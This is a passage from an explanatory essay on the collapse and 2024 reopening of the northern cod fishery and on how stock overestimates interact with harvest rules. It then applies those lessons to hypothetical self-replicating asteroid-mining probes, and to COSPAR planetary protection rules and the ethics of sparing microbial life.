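| 1990 | 125,000 | 199,000 | 219,000 |
| 1991 | – | 190,000 | 150,000 |
| 1992 | 50,000, by a June estimate | 120,000, until the closure in July | – |

In 1989 and 1990 together, boats caught 472,000 tonnes, nearly twice the advised amount. In March 1990, an independent panel under Leslie Harris urged cutting fishing mortality to 0.30 or less immediately, and to 0.20 as soon as possible. The minister refused a further cut that year because of the hardship it would cause. In 1991 the boats could not catch their full quota, much as in 1974.

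Earlier forecasts had made the quota harder to cut. A government task force predicted in 1982 that Canada's quota would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987, and investors paid for boats and processing plants expecting growth. The fishery supported about 31,000 jobs by 1991. The Harris panel observed that everyone who receives a licence or a loan expects enough fish to justify it.

On 2 July 1992 the government announced a two-year moratorium, but it lasted 32 years. Scientists at the time estimated the spawning stock at 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier and 1.6 million in the early 1960s.

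### Overfishing or cold water

The fishery closed during an unusually cold period. Capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. Cod grew more slowly and were in poorer condition. American plaice, which boats fished only lightly in the north, also declined. Offshore surveys found even fewer cod after the closure. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, concluded that the cod had moved south in the early 1990s, and that the change was not just the result of boats fishing out one local population after another.

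Canada's current model also supports a large environmental effect. Its estimate of natural mortality rises from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, according to the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). At that peak rate, 92 percent of the fish would die within a year even without fishing.

Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing alone explained the collapse, and that the stock had survived cold periods before. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, looked at six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993. They detected no fall in the number of young fish that should have replaced the adults, and their method would almost certainly have detected a fall of 20 percent. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality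 responsible for the collapse*, challenged the evidence for a jump in natural deaths. That evidence depended on the assumption that the survey's errors at different ages were independent, which the 1986 survey had already shown to be false.

Missing catch data can also distort estimates of natural mortality, because a fish that was caught but not reported can look like one that died naturally. In 1991 the European Community reported a catch about 40 percent below Canada's estimate from surveillance. The current model allows for incomplete reporting, but its correction is also an estimate.

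The environment probably made the final fall steeper and the recovery slower, but that does not excuse the quotas, because the overestimates and the refusal to follow the 1989 advice came before natural mortality peaked.

### What a doubled estimate does

A standard model of a fished stock is

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − H

B is the weight of the stock, r its growth rate when it is small, K the largest stock the sea can support, and H the catch per year. Suppose K is 1 million tonnes, r is 0.4, and the true stock is 400,000 tonnes. The stock then grows by 0.4 × 400,000 × 0.6, or 96,000 tonnes a year, before any fishing.

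A manager who wants to take 20 percent of a stock and estimates it at 800,000 tonnes sets a quota of 160,000. If the stock is actually 400,000 tonnes, it shrinks by 64,000 in the first year. With a correct estimate, the same 20 percent rule would give a quota of 80,000, and the stock would grow by 16,000.

If the manager repeats the error every year, the long-term result depends on b, the estimate divided by the true stock. With a target share h, growth and catch balance when

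B = K(1 − bh/r)

With a correct estimate (b = 1), the stock settles at 500,000 tonnes and the annual catch at 100,000 tonnes, the most this stock can sustain. If the estimate is 1.67 times the true stock, as the 1987 estimate was for cod, the stock settles at about 167,000 tonnes. If the estimate is twice the true stock, the boats take 40 percent of the stock each year and it declines towards zero.

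### Fixed tonnage, fixed share or a threshold

A manager could also set a tonnage once and leave it unchanged, or take a share of the stock but stop all fishing when the stock falls below a threshold. In the table, each rule starts with a true stock of 400,000 tonnes. The fixed tonnage is 20 percent of the first estimate, and the threshold is 200,000 tonnes. In the last column, the estimates are correct, but poor conditions halve r to 0.2.

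| Rule | Correct estimates | Estimates twice too high | Correct estimates, growth rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tonnage | Grows to about 724,000 tonnes | Gone in about 4 years | Gone in about 8.5 years |
| Fixed share of 20 percent | Grows to 500,000 tonnes | Halves in about 6 years and keeps falling | Halves in about 12.5 years and keeps falling |
| 20 percent, with a stop below the threshold | Grows to 500,000 tonnes | Falls to 100,000 tonnes in about 19 years, then fishing stops | Falls to 200,000 tonnes in about 12.5 years, then fishing stops |

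A fixed tonnage is the most dangerous of the three rules for a shrinking stock, because the boats take a larger share of the fish each year. A fixed share reduces the catch as the stock falls, provided that the estimates fall too. Only the threshold prevents complete collapse in every column, but if the estimate is twice the true stock, fishing doesn't stop until the stock is half the intended size.

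Closing large areas to fishing also directly limits the share of the stock that boats can catch. If boats can reach only a fifth of the fish, they cannot take more than a fifth, however wrong the assessment is. But cod move, so the share inside the closed areas may change.

### The reopening in 2024

The threshold can also be wrong. Canada now sets the lower threshold for northern cod at 40 percent of the spawning stock that would give the largest sustainable catch. The stock is in the "Critical Zone" below this threshold and in the "Healthy Zone" above twice that level. Scientists have revised the threshold downwards, partly because cod now grow and mature differently. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat warns that the stock's status has therefore tended to improve more than its weight justifies.

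The stock was at its lowest in 1995 and grew mainly between 2010 and 2016. Under a revised model and a new limit, it was no longer in the Critical Zone, and in June 2024 the Government of Canada (2024) ended the moratorium and set a commercial quota of 18,000 tonnes. It called the reopening responsible and promised economic benefits for the province.

The decision went against advice from the fisheries department. Officials recommended keeping the small existing fishery at 13,000 tonnes, according to FFAW-Unifor's *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024), a statement from the union that represents inshore fishers and was suing over the decision. The officials warned that the minister's choice, which also admitted large offshore boats, could increase the risk of a return to the Critical Zone. National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening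 cod fishery* quotes a briefing note in which political advisers argued that reopening would be "politically a victory". Noel Cadigan, who had worked for the department for many years, told reporters he was "baffled" (Saving Seafood, 2024).

According to Canada's National Observer, the department saw a more than one-in-five chance that the stock was still in the Critical Zone, and a moderately high risk that it would decline even without fishing. The offshore industry thought the quota was too small. *Cod fishery revival offers a resurgence of hope* (Lapointe, 2024) reported that the Atlantic Groundfish Council had sought a larger catch but respected the minister's cautious step.

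The 2026 assessment puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, up from 338,000 in 2024, with a 70 percent chance that it is in the Healthy Zone. This growth does little to settle the dispute, because the recommended and chosen catches differed by only 5,000 tonnes, about 1.5 percent of the 2024 spawning stock. Capelin, which cod eat, were also near their highest level since the collapse.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2025 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* set the commercial quota at 38,000 tonnes, and its *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* raised it to 59,000. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, had asked for no increase until the stock had grown for longer. It expects the catch from all sources to rise by about 55 percent in a year. The government projects a 44 percent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if the annual catch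 is 64,301 tonnes.

The data still conflict. Since 2020, fishers have returned fewer tags from marked cod than scientists expected, which implies a lower fishing rate than the catches and surveys do. The assessors left these tags out of the model, and its estimates stopped shifting with each new year of data. They describe this as an interim measure because they do not know why the returns fell. Nobody measures the recreational catch directly, and the old estimates of it depended on the same tags.

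### Whether other fisheries overestimate their stocks

Stock estimates have also been wrong for other fisheries. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) compared original estimates for 230 fisheries with later estimates for the same years. The two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and the original estimates were generally too high for overfished stocks. According to AAAS's *Fishery assessment models*, the results suggest that 85 percent more stocks have collapsed than managers recognise.

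Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, add that estimates for sustainably fished stocks were roughly accurate. They use the term "phantom recoveries" for reported increases in overfished stocks that later assessments did not confirm. The errors are therefore concentrated in overfished stocks, which are the least able to withstand them.

Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, replied in Saving Seafood (2024) that many of the recommended precautions are already in place and that many managers compare their estimates with past trends. These comparisons help only if managers lower the quota when they find a bias.

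The comparison also has a statistical weakness, because the later estimate is better informed but still not the true stock size. If researchers use it to decide which stocks are overfished, their sample will contain many stocks whose latest estimate happens to be too low, and the earlier estimates for those stocks will look too high by comparison. Random errors could therefore produce part of the pattern. They would not explain the northern cod revision, which further surveys and the closure itself confirmed.

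### Whether owning a share of the catch helps

A catch share gives a fisher or company the right to a fixed fraction of the total quota, and often lets them sell that right. The owner doesn't need to race others for fish, and benefits if the stock grows. In 2008, Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham tested whether catch shares help prevent collapse, using catch records from 1950 to 2003 for more than 11,000 fisheries, of which 121 used catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its past maximum. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others.

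Catch shares may not explain all of the difference between the two groups of fisheries. Governments tend to introduce them in well-run fisheries, and although Costello and colleagues tried to correct for this, they could not assign fisheries to the groups at random. Catch shares also come with a limit on the total catch, which many of the other fisheries lacked. A low catch can result from a strict quota or a fall in demand as well as from a shortage of fish. Timothy Essington examined North American catch-share fisheries in 2010 and found that catch shares mainly made catches and harvest rates steadier and did not consistently increase the size of the stocks.

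Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000) argues that exclusive, permanent fishing rights would probably have prevented the cod collapse, because owners who cut their catch would have known that rivals could not take the fish they left. Such owners might have accepted the 1989 advice sooner than the minister did. But until 1988 the advice was too optimistic, and owners who trusted it would have overfished too. Canada's offshore companies had begun experimenting with company allocations in the early 1980s, but these were not the permanent rights that Probe International proposes.

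Several probes that shared one system could divide its quota in the same way. This would remove the incentive to mine before the others did, but if the total quota were double what it should be, the probes could together take twice the intended amount while each stayed within its share.

### From cod to asteroids

A probe that estimated its remaining supplies from its own mining output could make the same error as the trawlers. Suppose one asteroid in twenty is rich in a metal the factory needs, and the probe can recognise the rich ones from a distance. It would mine those first, and its output per tonne of rock would stay constant until the last of them was gone. A survey of randomly chosen asteroids would reveal the decline much earlier.

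Averaging estimates from sister probes would not correct an error caused by a design flaw they all share, just as averaging over ages could not correct the 1986 survey. A probe could check its estimates by a method that does not depend on mining, such as measuring the belt's gravitational pull on the planets. That would give the belt's total mass but not the amount of a scarce element.

A probe has an advantage over a fisheries minister because no jobs depend on its quota. It could cut its mining on the day a new estimate arrived. About six years passed between the 1986 survey and the cod closure, and a REPRO factory would grow by only about 8 percent in that time. A probe that needed approval from distant builders first would lose this advantage.

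The largest difference is that asteroids do not regrow. With r at zero, the equation for the stock becomes dB/dt = −H, so no annual catch is sustainable and the quota has to be a single allowance for all time. This limits the harm from an overestimate. If a probe's quota is 10 percent of a belt, and the estimate of the belt's size is twice the real figure, the probe takes 20 percent and leaves 80 percent. In the cod example, the same error is repeated every year and destroys the stock.

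A mined belt also cannot recover, so a moratorium on mining would only preserve what was left. Northern cod did return to a level that scientists consider healthy, though it took more than thirty years. But asteroids do not die naturally, and they stay in predictable orbits. Closed areas, like the planetary parks proposed for the Solar System, would therefore protect asteroids more reliably than they would protect cod, even if the estimate for the whole belt were wrong.

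## Leaving inhabited worlds alone: planetary protection rules

Builders could protect alien life by closing whole worlds to their probes, even without knowing how much life was there, but the best-known probe schemes include no such rule. In the simulations by Nicholson and Forgan, probes that reach a star "scan for signs of life, and create a copy of themselves", whatever the scan finds. Freitas also designed REPRO to search for life and intelligence, but its factory package lands on a gas giant's moon without waiting for the result.

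Space agencies already follow a rule that comes closer to an exemption for living worlds. The rule, called planetary protection, limits the chance that a spacecraft will carry Earth microbes to a place where they could grow.

### The treaty and the categories

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination". It also requires them to prevent harm to Earth from material they bring back. Haqq-Misra (2023) points out in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that the treaty does not define harmful contamination. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, supplies the details. The latest version of its policy, published in January (COSPAR, 2026), has five categories.

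| Category | Missions | Examples of targets | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body that reveals little about the origin of life | Mercury, Io, some asteroids | Documentation |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest where contamination is a remote risk | The Moon, Venus, comets, giant planets | More detailed documentation |
| III | Flybys and orbiters where contamination is a significant risk | Mars, icy worlds | Clean assembly and a low chance of accidental impact |
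| IV | Landers where contamination is a significant risk | Mars, icy worlds | Limits on microbes, sometimes sterilization |
| V | Missions that return samples to Earth | Any | Strict containment if the sample might hold life |

COSPAR limits the number of bacterial spores a lander may carry to Mars. These are dormant cells that can survive heat and drying. An ordinary lander may carry up to 500,000, including at most 300,000 on its surfaces. A lander that will search for living organisms, or enter a region where Earth microbes might grow, may carry at most 30 on its surfaces. This limit applies either to the whole lander or to the parts that touch the samples or the region. An orbiter need not meet the spore limits if its chance of hitting Mars is at most 1 percent in the first 20 years and 5 percent in the next 30.

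The 2026 version adds a common rule for icy worlds, which are round bodies with a crust made mostly of water ice. A mission to one belongs in Category III or IV by default. To qualify for Category II, its team must show that the chance of any part of the craft reaching a place warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years is below one in 10,000. No known Earth organism can reproduce below that temperature. For a Category III or IV mission, the team must show that the chance of a living microbe reaching such a place is below one in 10,000.

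The US National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System Bodies* (2012) notes that "harmful contamination" could mean harm to alien organisms or harm to the study of them, and that COSPAR and NASA chose the second meaning for their planetary protection policy. That policy would therefore give no reason to spare a living world once the probe had finished studying it.

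### Where one in 10,000 came from

The number goes back to a calculation by Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman in the 1960s. They wanted biologists to complete 1,200 successful experiments on Mars with a 99.9 percent chance that no spacecraft would contaminate the planet first. This left a total risk of 0.001, which they divided equally between landers and craft that might hit Mars by accident. For small risks, their equation reduces to

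0.001 = L · σ · g + n · i

L is the number of landers, σ is the average number of live microbes each releases, and g is the chance that a released microbe grows and spreads. The number of flybys and orbiters is n, and each has a chance i of hitting Mars.

*A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards* lists the values that Sagan and Coleman assumed. Each lander would carry 20 experiments and have a 90 percent chance of working. Each experiment on a working lander would have about a 10 percent chance of success. The chance of growth, g, was 0.01, and there would be 30 flybys and orbiters. The calculation is then

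L = 1,200 / (20 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 667

σ = 0.0005 / (667 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000075

i = 0.0005 / 30 ≈ 0.000017

Sagan and Coleman published somewhat higher figures, about 0.0002 for σ and 0.00004 for i, which the *Critique* corrected. In May 1964 a COSPAR study group in Florence used the same method with slightly different inputs. In *Contamination of Mars* (1967), Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg recall that each member present gave a best estimate for every input, and that the group settled on one in 10,000 after several rounds.

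The *Critique* objected that the result assumed far too many missions. With the other inputs unchanged, a limit of one in 10,000 implied about 555 lander launches in roughly a decade. For a more realistic 30 landers, the limit could have been nearly 20 times looser.

The 1964 limit applied to the chance that a Mars lander had even one live microbe aboard. In 2000 a National Research Council committee applied the same number to a different risk, the chance of contaminating the ocean of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, and COSPAR adopted it for icy bodies in 2011. The council's 2012 committee found no recorded rationale for the number and could not derive one. It kept the limit because the limit was cautious and missions had shown they could meet it. The 1967 account does explain how the study group reached the number, but the inputs were guesses about Mars and give no particular reason to use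 it for Europa.

### How missions meet the limit

Engineers usually estimate the chance of contamination by multiplying six factors:

P = N₀ · R · Pₛ · Pᵢ · Pᵣ · P₉

The factors are, in order, the number of microbes on the craft, the share left after cleaning, and the chances that a microbe survives the journey, that the craft hits the protected world, that the microbe gets out of the wreck, and that it grows. Suppose a craft has a million microbes and cleaning leaves a tenth of them. If the remaining factors are 0.001, 0.001, 0.1 and 0.001, the result is one in 100,000, so the mission passes. If the chance of growth is actually 100 times higher than assumed, the result is one in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.

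Errors of that size are plausible. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* reports that estimates made between 1964 and 1978 of the chance of microbial growth on Mars differed by up to ten orders of magnitude. The National Research Council added that the standard test misses most kinds of microbe, and that the factors being multiplied often depend on one another. Its 2012 committee proposed replacing the multiplication with seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the target lacks liquid water or a usable source of chemical energy. If any one answer ruled out the danger, the mission would need no further measures. Otherwise, it would have to heat the whole craft. COSPAR's 2026 policy still uses probabilities.

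Brener and Cockell (2025), in *Rethinking planetary protection*, argue that a microbe either can or cannot multiply faster than it dies in a given place, so its growth there is not a matter of chance. A probability can still express ignorance about the place, but it should not be multiplied by the number of microbes, because they all face the same conditions. In the example above, an impact would release about ten live microbes. If there is one chance in 1,000 that Europa suits them, the chance of contamination is about one in a million, not one in 100,000. But if Europa suits them, nearly every later craft that hits it will contaminate it too.

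NASA used heat to kill microbes on its two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976. Technicians sealed the landers in protective shells and kept every part at 111.7°C or more for 30 hours. The National Academies credit this treatment with a 10,000-fold reduction in microbes. The biology team also wanted the chance of contaminating its own experiment to be less than one in a million.

Other missions rely on avoiding contact. In 2003 NASA steered the Galileo orbiter into Jupiter before it ran out of fuel, so that it could not later hit Europa. In 2017 it sent Cassini into Saturn to protect the moons Enceladus and Titan. Europe's JUICE spacecraft will fly past Europa twice. *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission* (2026) reports that the mission team avoided most of the contamination-risk calculation by showing that the chance of hitting Europa, including over the next 1,000 years,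 is below one in 10,000. JUICE is allowed to end its mission by crashing on Ganymede because material there would take at least 7,000 years to sink from the surface to warmer ice.

A probe could copy JUICE's approach, since avoiding a world requires only good navigation and no knowledge of alien biology. But operators could dispose of Galileo and Cassini because the spacecraft's engines still worked, whereas a factory that broke down on an icy moon would stay there.

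### Who enforces the rule

COSPAR's policy is voluntary, and COSPAR cannot stop a launch or fine anyone. Governments enforce the policy through their space agencies and launch licences. The Outer Space Treaty binds the states that have joined it, 115 by Haqq-Misra's count. Article VI makes those states responsible for private companies' space activities, which they must authorize and continually supervise. A state can still withdraw from the treaty or ignore it.

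Reviewers in this system cannot assess cargo that nobody declares, as the case of the Israeli lander Beresheet showed. It crashed on the Moon on 11 April 2019 carrying human DNA samples and thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long that can survive extreme drying (Scientific American's *Tardigrades Were Already on the Moon*). The Arch Mission Foundation had put them in an archive aboard the lander. SpaceIL, which built Beresheet, did not know about them, according to The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 3)*. The US regulator that reviewed the payload apparently did not know either (Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here*). Sterilization was not required, because the Moon is in Category II.

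Interstellar probes would be much harder to supervise. An instruction to a probe at Barnard's star would take six years to arrive, and the factory might have been working for centuries before anyone noticed a problem. COSPAR has no specific requirements for interstellar missions. Haqq-Misra notes that states keep ownership of objects they construct on other worlds, so a government might be legally responsible for every descendant of its probe, including those it could never contact in time. The treaty would not bind another civilization's probes.

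### Three disputed signs of life

A rule that protects living worlds also needs a way to recognise them, and three cases show how difficult that is.

Each Viking lander ran a labelled-release experiment, which added nutrients containing radioactive carbon to Martian soil. The soil gave off radioactive gas, as it would if microbes were digesting the nutrients. Soil first heated to 160°C gave off almost none, which also fitted a biological explanation. But further doses of nutrients did not produce the steady new release that growing microbes would, and another instrument found no convincing organic matter in the soil. In 2008 the Phoenix lander discovered perchlorate, a reactive salt, and in 2013 Richard Quinn and colleagues showed that radiation can turn it into compounds that would produce a similar release of gas. Most researchers now favour a chemical explanation. Gilbert Levin, who designed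 the experiment, maintained until his death in 2021 that it had found life.

In 2024 the Perseverance rover found a mudstone called Cheyava Falls, with dark-rimmed spots and organic carbon. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the spots contain minerals that microbes often help form on Earth. Reactions without life can make the same minerals, but often at temperatures the rock shows no sign of having reached. NASA calls the find a "potential biosignature", meaning it could have a biological origin but needs more study. Perseverance drilled a sample, which is still on Mars.

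In April 2025 Nikku Madhusudhan and colleagues reported signs of dimethyl sulphide or a related gas in the atmosphere of K2-18b, a planet about 124 light-years away. On Earth these gases come mainly from living things. Noise had roughly a 0.3 percent chance of producing the signal, so the result fell well short of the usual standard for a discovery. Other teams reanalysed the data and found that they could explain it with different gases, or without any such gas, so the detection remains unconfirmed. Even a confirmed detection would not prove that the planet has life, because at least one comet also contains dimethyl sulphide.

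A visiting probe could settle the question about the gas on K2-18b by measuring the atmosphere directly. Like Viking, though, it might be unable to tell whether living things caused an unfamiliar reaction. Life under kilometres of ice would be even harder to find. A probe that landed to look for it might detect microbes it had brought along, so it should finish its remote observations before landing.

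### What to do with an ambiguous result

Builders could tell a probe to spare a world unless it has shown the world to be lifeless, or to use a world unless it has shown that something lives there. The two rules differ only when the evidence is unclear, which may happen often.

Suppose probes examine 10,000 worlds, of which 100 have life. Among the inhabited worlds, 50 give clear signs of life, 45 give ambiguous results and 5 look lifeless. Among the other 9,900, a fifth give ambiguous results and the rest look lifeless.

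| Rule | Inhabited worlds used | Lifeless worlds left unused |
|---|---|---|
| Spare unless shown lifeless | 5 | 1,980 |
| Use unless shown alive | 50 | 0 |

The cautious rule saves 45 inhabited worlds by giving up 1,980 lifeless ones. One ambiguous world in 45 has life, so using all of them makes sense only if the harm of ruining an inhabited world is less than 45 times the benefit of using a world. A probe that can mine an asteroid in the same system gains little from using an ambiguous world, so the cautious rule is the better choice for most probes.

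Planetary protection rules already tend to favor caution when the evidence is uncertain. Sagan and colleagues argued that anyone who wants to relax the standards should bear the burden of proof. For samples from icy worlds and small bodies, COSPAR asks six questions, such as whether the evidence indicates that the body never had liquid water. A sample needs containment if every answer is "no" or "uncertain". A single well-supported "yes" is enough to release it, so the system depends heavily on the quality of that answer.

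A probe could also postpone the decision. Some scientists still dispute whether Viking found life on Mars fifty years ago, but a REPRO factory could study a possibly inhabited world from a distance during the 500 years it spent growing on an asteroid.

### Ten billion visits

A risk of one in 10,000 is small for one mission but not for a lineage. If each visit has an independent chance p of contaminating a world, the chance that n visits contaminate none is

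(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

With p at one in 10,000, there is about a 63 percent chance of at least one contamination in 10,000 visits. In 10^10 visits to worlds where Earth life could grow, the expected number is

10^10 × 10^−4 = 1,000,000

COSPAR's limit was meant for far fewer missions. The National Research Council considered the limit consistent with a 1,000-year period of exploration if each icy body received no more than one mission per decade. That would be 100 missions to each body, with a combined risk of about 1 percent.

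In 1969, COSPAR limited the total risk of contaminating each planet to one in 1,000 and divided that risk among the spacefaring nations. A lineage could likewise divide a total risk among its probes, as with copy permits. But dividing one chance in 1,000 among 10^10 visits would allow each visit only one chance in 10^13, which no builder could verify by testing. Forbidding probes to land on possibly habitable worlds would be more practical, although a navigation error could still cause a probe to land on one.

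Whether a million contaminations is unacceptable depends partly on what the builders value. On Mars, a single contamination could spoil the only nearby example of another biology. Across the Galaxy, a million contaminations would affect 0.01 percent of the worlds visited and leave the rest available for study. Builders who value each living world for its own sake would still consider every contamination a loss.

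The risk might also change from one generation to the next. A copy made of metal from a lifeless moon would carry few Earth microbes, perhaps none. But if its parent had taken ice from an inhabited world, the copy could carry that world's microbes to another star. COSPAR requires missions returning from places that might have life to "break the chain of contact", so that unsterilized material from the surface reaches Earth only if it is contained. Probes would need a similar precaution at every departure. Every descendant would also inherit any flaw in the life detector.

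### A world, its moons or the whole system

The narrowest exemption would cover only the living world itself, so it would not prevent indirect harm. Dismantling Earth's Moon would leave Earth's surface untouched but shrink the largest ocean tides by about two-thirds. Debris from a factory on one moon could fall on another. COSPAR partly allows for this by requiring teams to consider impacts on other bodies of interest near the target. REPRO's small moon would probably be in Category II, because a body 100 km across is usually too small to be round, but a neighbouring moon might have an ocean.

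Haqq-Misra discusses a much wider exemption, "interstellar parks", which would protect entire planets or planetary systems and allow little or no exploration on site. This would prevent most indirect harm, but the builders would have to decide where each system ends. Combined with the cautious rule, the parks could also stop a lineage from spreading. Nobody has shown that Mars, Europa or Enceladus is lifeless, so the Solar System would be off limits, and many other systems might be too. As with false occupancies, a lineage that makes few launches per probe stops growing if it skips too many systems. A workable compromise would be to protect the living world and its moons but let probes mine distant asteroids.

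None of these exemptions covers life that has yet to begin. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the oldest widely accepted fossils are about 3.5 billion years old. A probe that arrived early enough could have correctly reported that Earth was lifeless and then mined it. Protection for future life would have to last billions of years. COSPAR's policy protects the study of the chemistry that leads to life, but only for 50 years from launch for Mars and 1,000 years for icy worlds.

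Builders could instead exempt any world with lasting liquid water and suitable temperatures, whether or not it has life. COSPAR made a similar choice when it based its icy-world rule on temperature. A probe can measure temperature more reliably than it can recognise alien life, so this rule would avoid many ambiguous results. But it would miss life that needs no water and would protect some worlds that never develop life.

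### Whether microbes deserve protection

The scientific argument for sparing microbes is strongest while they are unstudied. If life on Mars began separately from life on Earth, it would be the first evidence that life can start more than once, and contamination could destroy or confuse that evidence. Christopher McKay, a planetary scientist at NASA, adds an ethical argument in *Scientist: Keep Mars Pristine*. He argues that contaminating Mars with even one Earth bacterium may be a serious matter, and that exploration should be "biologically reversible", so that people could later remove any microbes they had brought. Sagan wrote in *Cosmos* that if Mars has life, people should leave the planet to the Martians, even if the Martians are only microbes.

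Someone who sees no value in a single bacterium could still value an entire separate biology, or what it might become in a few billion years. Critics reply that microbes cannot suffer or want anything, and that people kill them in enormous numbers whenever they boil water or take antibiotics, but killing some members of a common species does not destroy the only life on a planet. Haqq-Misra describes another view, planetocentric ethics, in which planets should be preserved in proportion to how unusual they are, even if they have no life.

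The disagreement over how much microbes matter is most important when an inhabited world has something the probe cannot get elsewhere. REPRO could get everything it needs from lifeless bodies, so its builders could leave microbes alone without first settling that disagreement.
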